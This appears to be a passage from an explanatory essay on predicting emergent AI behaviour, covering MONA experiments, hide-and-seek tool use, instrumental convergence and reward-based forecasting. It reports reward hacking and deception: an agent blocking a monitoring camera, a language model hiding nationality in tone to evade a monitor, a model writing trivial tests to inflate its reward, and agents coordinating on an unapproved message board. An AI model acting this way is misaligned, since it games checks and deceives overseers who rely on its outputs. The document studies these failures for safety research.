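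The researchers tested this in a small world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent on a 4-by-4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If the intended route took 6 steps and the blocking route took 20, the agent would score 0.94 and 1.80 respectively. Using the box as a screen counts as emergent tool use because the agent isn't directly rewarded for blocking the camera.

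Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the task they intended, in which the first box earns 1 point and every further box loses 1. They then approved actions according to how good the resulting position was for that policy. Moving a box towards the camera delays the first delivery, so it gets less approval than pushing the box towards the hole. The extra point that the agent could earn later does not affect the decision.

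Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary PPO, agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, they never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9%. MONA also removed the trick from an agent that already used it. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

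However, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which made the overseer's job easy. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, agents had to look more than one step ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which agents did the task without blocking the camera. But they could see at which horizon agents began to block it, and designers who don't know what trick to look for would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

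Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on sampled moves to predict intended and unintended behaviour. The best run showed no camera-blocking, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to show unintended behaviour. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once.

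### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy just because it works, so it will miss good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer approving one move at a time would probably have discouraged it.

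An agent trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the return that an expert could expect from the resulting state. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, which may not be the action the expert would have picked.

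The researchers designed another of their tests so that a model would lose reward by ignoring a loan applicant's nationality. A language model rewrote the loan application without the nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. In the data they built, nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for the rewarded decision and lost 1 point for the other. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

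The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above that limit, even though a monitor deducted points for any reference to nationality in the rewritten application and found almost none. This model had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances in more doubtful terms for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. Both models received the same rewards for the rewriting step, so rewarding the step was not enough to keep the model to the process its designers intended.

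The researchers then based approval on results, by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and using the copy's decision to set the approval. The hidden signals returned because tone influenced the copy's decisions too. This is awkward for designers, since checking how a step turns out is often much easier than judging it in advance.

MONA also doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat, as when a model writes a program that contains the expected answers. Adjusting the planning horizon isn't a reliable way to control behaviour either. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They developed MONA for future systems whose plans people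 can't evaluate.

### Frequent steps with the wrong purpose

The opposing argument is that a reward for a step lets designers foresee how often the agent will take it, but not what the agent will use it for or whether it will help. A third experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows the problem. A language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for the share of tests its program passed.

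Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote ten correct tests, but after about 500 training steps these were typically the same trivial test repeated ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the model's program returned the list unchanged. Longer programs lost points, so this program scored higher than one that sorted the list. The count of correct tests would have looked excellent, but the programs did badly on separate tests that the model had not written.

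The model trained with MONA received the same rewards but didn't write bad tests, even though the reward for tests still ignored how much of the problem they covered. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the separate tests. The step reward alone therefore didn't cause the bad tests. They raised the total reward by making the next reward easier to get, and MONA prevents a later reward from influencing an earlier step. The objection applies most strongly to the usual combination, in which designers add step rewards to an outcome reward and let the agent maximise the total.

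Language models trained with tool bonuses have similar problems. Dong and colleagues' models, for example, answered first and called the tool afterwards. An outcome reward makes the number of calls harder to foresee but more informative. If calls become more common under an outcome reward, they probably improve the answers, at least at the time, whereas an increase under a bonus may be due only to the bonus. The inference isn't perfect, because an outcome reward doesn't remove harmless habits.

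### When a behaviour will appear

The clearest advantage of rewarding steps is that the wait for success is easier to predict. In the idealised task of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, the wait with step rewards averages 60 episodes, with a standard deviation of about 23. When only the finished task earns a reward, the average and the standard deviation are both about a million episodes. One run in twenty would take more than three million episodes, and another one in twenty would succeed within about 51,000.

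The difference arises because longer and shorter waits tend to offset each other when there are several of them, which can't happen with a single long wait. These figures leave out the training needed to make each step reliable, which adds more variation. But they suggest that rewarding only the result will produce large differences between runs by chance alone.

Changing the rules makes the timing even harder to predict. In the food protection game, the hiders lost a point for standing too close to a wall after the preparation phase, and they learned to trap the seekers after about 70 billion samples of experience. When Baker and colleagues removed the penalty, the hiders needed 35 billion samples. When the penalty applied from the beginning of the episode, they needed 140 billion. A designer who used the timing from one version to decide how long to train another could have stopped long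 before the hiders learned to trap the seekers.

Logging intermediate steps, like the ones in Minecraft, can give designers some warning before a behaviour appears. But they have to know which steps to log, and a designer who expected a large fort probably wouldn't have thought to count seekers in corners.

### When the settings change

The number of strategies that emerge in hide-and-seek depends on how much the layouts vary during training. Baker and colleagues reduced the variation in stages while keeping the batch size fixed.

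| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
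| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Team size didn't affect the number of strategies when there were random walls, but without walls there were either four strategies or two, depending on team size. Someone who tested team size only with random walls would have concluded that it didn't matter. Designers can't discover interactions like this by changing one setting at a time, and testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation as settings are added.

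Baker and colleagues found an even sharper change in a game with moving food. Three hiders and two seekers played in an open area with eight elongated boxes. Only one food pellet was available at a time, and when a hider ate it, another appeared elsewhere in a central square. To eat safely, the hiders needed a fort that enclosed the whole square.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the play area's side | What the hiders learned | Samples needed |
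|---|---|---|
| One-sixth | A fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| One-fifth | A fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| One-quarter | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food | |

Lengthening the food area's sides from one-fifth to one-quarter of the room's makes the perimeter only 25% longer, but the hiders stopped building around the food altogether. Anyone predicting from the earlier game with fixed pellets would have expected forts, because its food area also had sides a quarter as long as the room's and hiders did build forts there. They probably did so because they only had to surround five pellets lying close together.

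The effect of a step reward can also vary greatly between settings. When Ma and colleagues added the same tool bonus to two vision models, one began to call its tool much more often, but the other hardly changed. Nobody knows whether rewarding the hiders for building forts would have kept them building when the food square grew.

Some emergent behaviour is stable once it has appeared. In the food protection game, the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner under every version of the wall penalty. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders stayed near the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box, so a penalty meant to keep them away from the walls led to another use of a tool. The researchers had failed to predict the trap, but anyone who had seen it in one version could have predicted it in the next. A trial run may predict such behaviour better than reasoning about the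 reward does.

### What the agent will do somewhere new

It is much less clear which approach makes behaviour easier to predict in situations that training didn't include. The keys-and-chests agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use, although only chests had earned a reward.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on applications but nothing else, including the decision that earned a point. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse on the altered applications, while the one trained with MONA was unaffected. Someone who knew that the MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality could have predicted its result. However, both models had the same step rewards, so the test compares two ways of using step rewards rather than step rewards with outcome rewards.

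Even a well-chosen training method may not determine how a language model behaves in new situations. Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA only removes an incentive. A model that has acquired a character from other parts of its training may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Foreseeing the need but not the tool

Designers may be able to predict that an agent will seek a tool even if they can't predict which one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called the idea *instrumental convergence*. He argued that some means, such as resources, better technology and staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal, so we should expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to pursue them even if we don't know its goal.

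Applied to hide-and-seek, the argument predicts that seekers facing a wall will benefit from some way over it and that hiders guarding food will benefit from some kind of barrier, but it doesn't predict box surfing. Communication is also widely useful. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had approved.

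Farquhar and colleagues prove more precisely where such incentives can arise. In their framework, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the agent's reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect every later state and reward, so the incentive can extend to anything up to the end of the episode, including a camera. Under MONA, it extends only to the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may therefore still have an incentive to mislead its overseer about the present step. The theorem identifies what an agent might gain from controlling, but not how much it would gain or which object it would use.

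In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes much of Bostrom's list. He finds that a rational agent whose desires were picked at random would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires and keep more choices open for later, but would have no such tendency towards the other means on the list, including acquiring resources. If he is right, it is safer to expect an agent to want a tool that opens up new options than to expect it to collect tools in general, though he is not writing about ramps and boxes.

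Another reason for caution is that an agent may never discover a means that would help it. In the experiments, plain PPO didn't learn to use the stick in the trap-tube task, although the agent could not get the food without it. The hiders with the largest food square left the food alone, although a bigger fort would have let them eat. Arguments about what a rational agent would want are much more useful for agents that can work out what would help them than for agents that have to discover it by chance.

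### Forecasting from the reward before training

The most direct way to foresee behaviour would be to calculate it from the reward. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tried to predict what a language model would become after training on a new reward, without doing that training. They used copies of the model already trained on other rewards.

Their method builds on a known result about training with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then the best possible model has probabilities proportional to

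π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Adding two rewards together therefore means multiplying their effects on the probabilities. Suppose the new reward equals α₁ times one old reward plus α₂ times another, and π₁ and π₂ are the models trained on those. The new model's probabilities are then proportional to

π₀ × (π₁ / π₀)^α₁ × (π₂ / π₀)^α₂

For example, suppose a response has a probability of 1% in the starting model, 4% in a model trained to make correct tool calls and 0.5% in one trained to keep its reasoning short. If the new reward is correctness plus a quarter of the reward for brevity, the forecast is 1% × 4 × 0.5^0.25, or about 3.4%, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%. Hamidieh and colleagues approximate this by applying the formula to one token at a time.

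The researchers then trained models on the new rewards to check the forecasts. For three mixtures of correctness and length rewards in mathematics, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and the predicted length was within 15 tokens. The best single existing model could be off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. For tool calls, they mixed rewards for correct calls and short reasoning. With a weight of 0.25 on brevity, the predicted and actual reasoning lengths were similar. With higher weights, both were much shorter, and the predicted and actual rates of correct calls were about equal.

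Many new rewards are not mixtures of old ones. For these, Hamidieh and colleagues look for the combination of existing models that best accounts for the new reward on a sample of responses, then check the fit on responses they had set aside to get a *coverage* score. They tested 50 forecasts and counted one as a failure if it achieved less than half of the reward gained by training and was no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Three of the 23 forecasts with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with poor coverage. The score is a useful warning but not a firm rule, since on one set of rewards it was close to zero and the forecasts still achieved more than half of the gain.

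The mathematics rewards depended partly on the final answer, while the tool-calling rewards depended on the calls themselves, so the method can be applied to either approach. But it depends on what the sampled responses contain, and Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a new reward might lead a model to exploit something rare or missing in them. They have not tested whether their forecasts reveal unintended effects. Their language models were small, with 0.6 billion parameters in most tests and 1.7 billion for tool calls. A method like this would have been little help with box surfing, because seekers began doing it only after hundreds of millions of training episodes.
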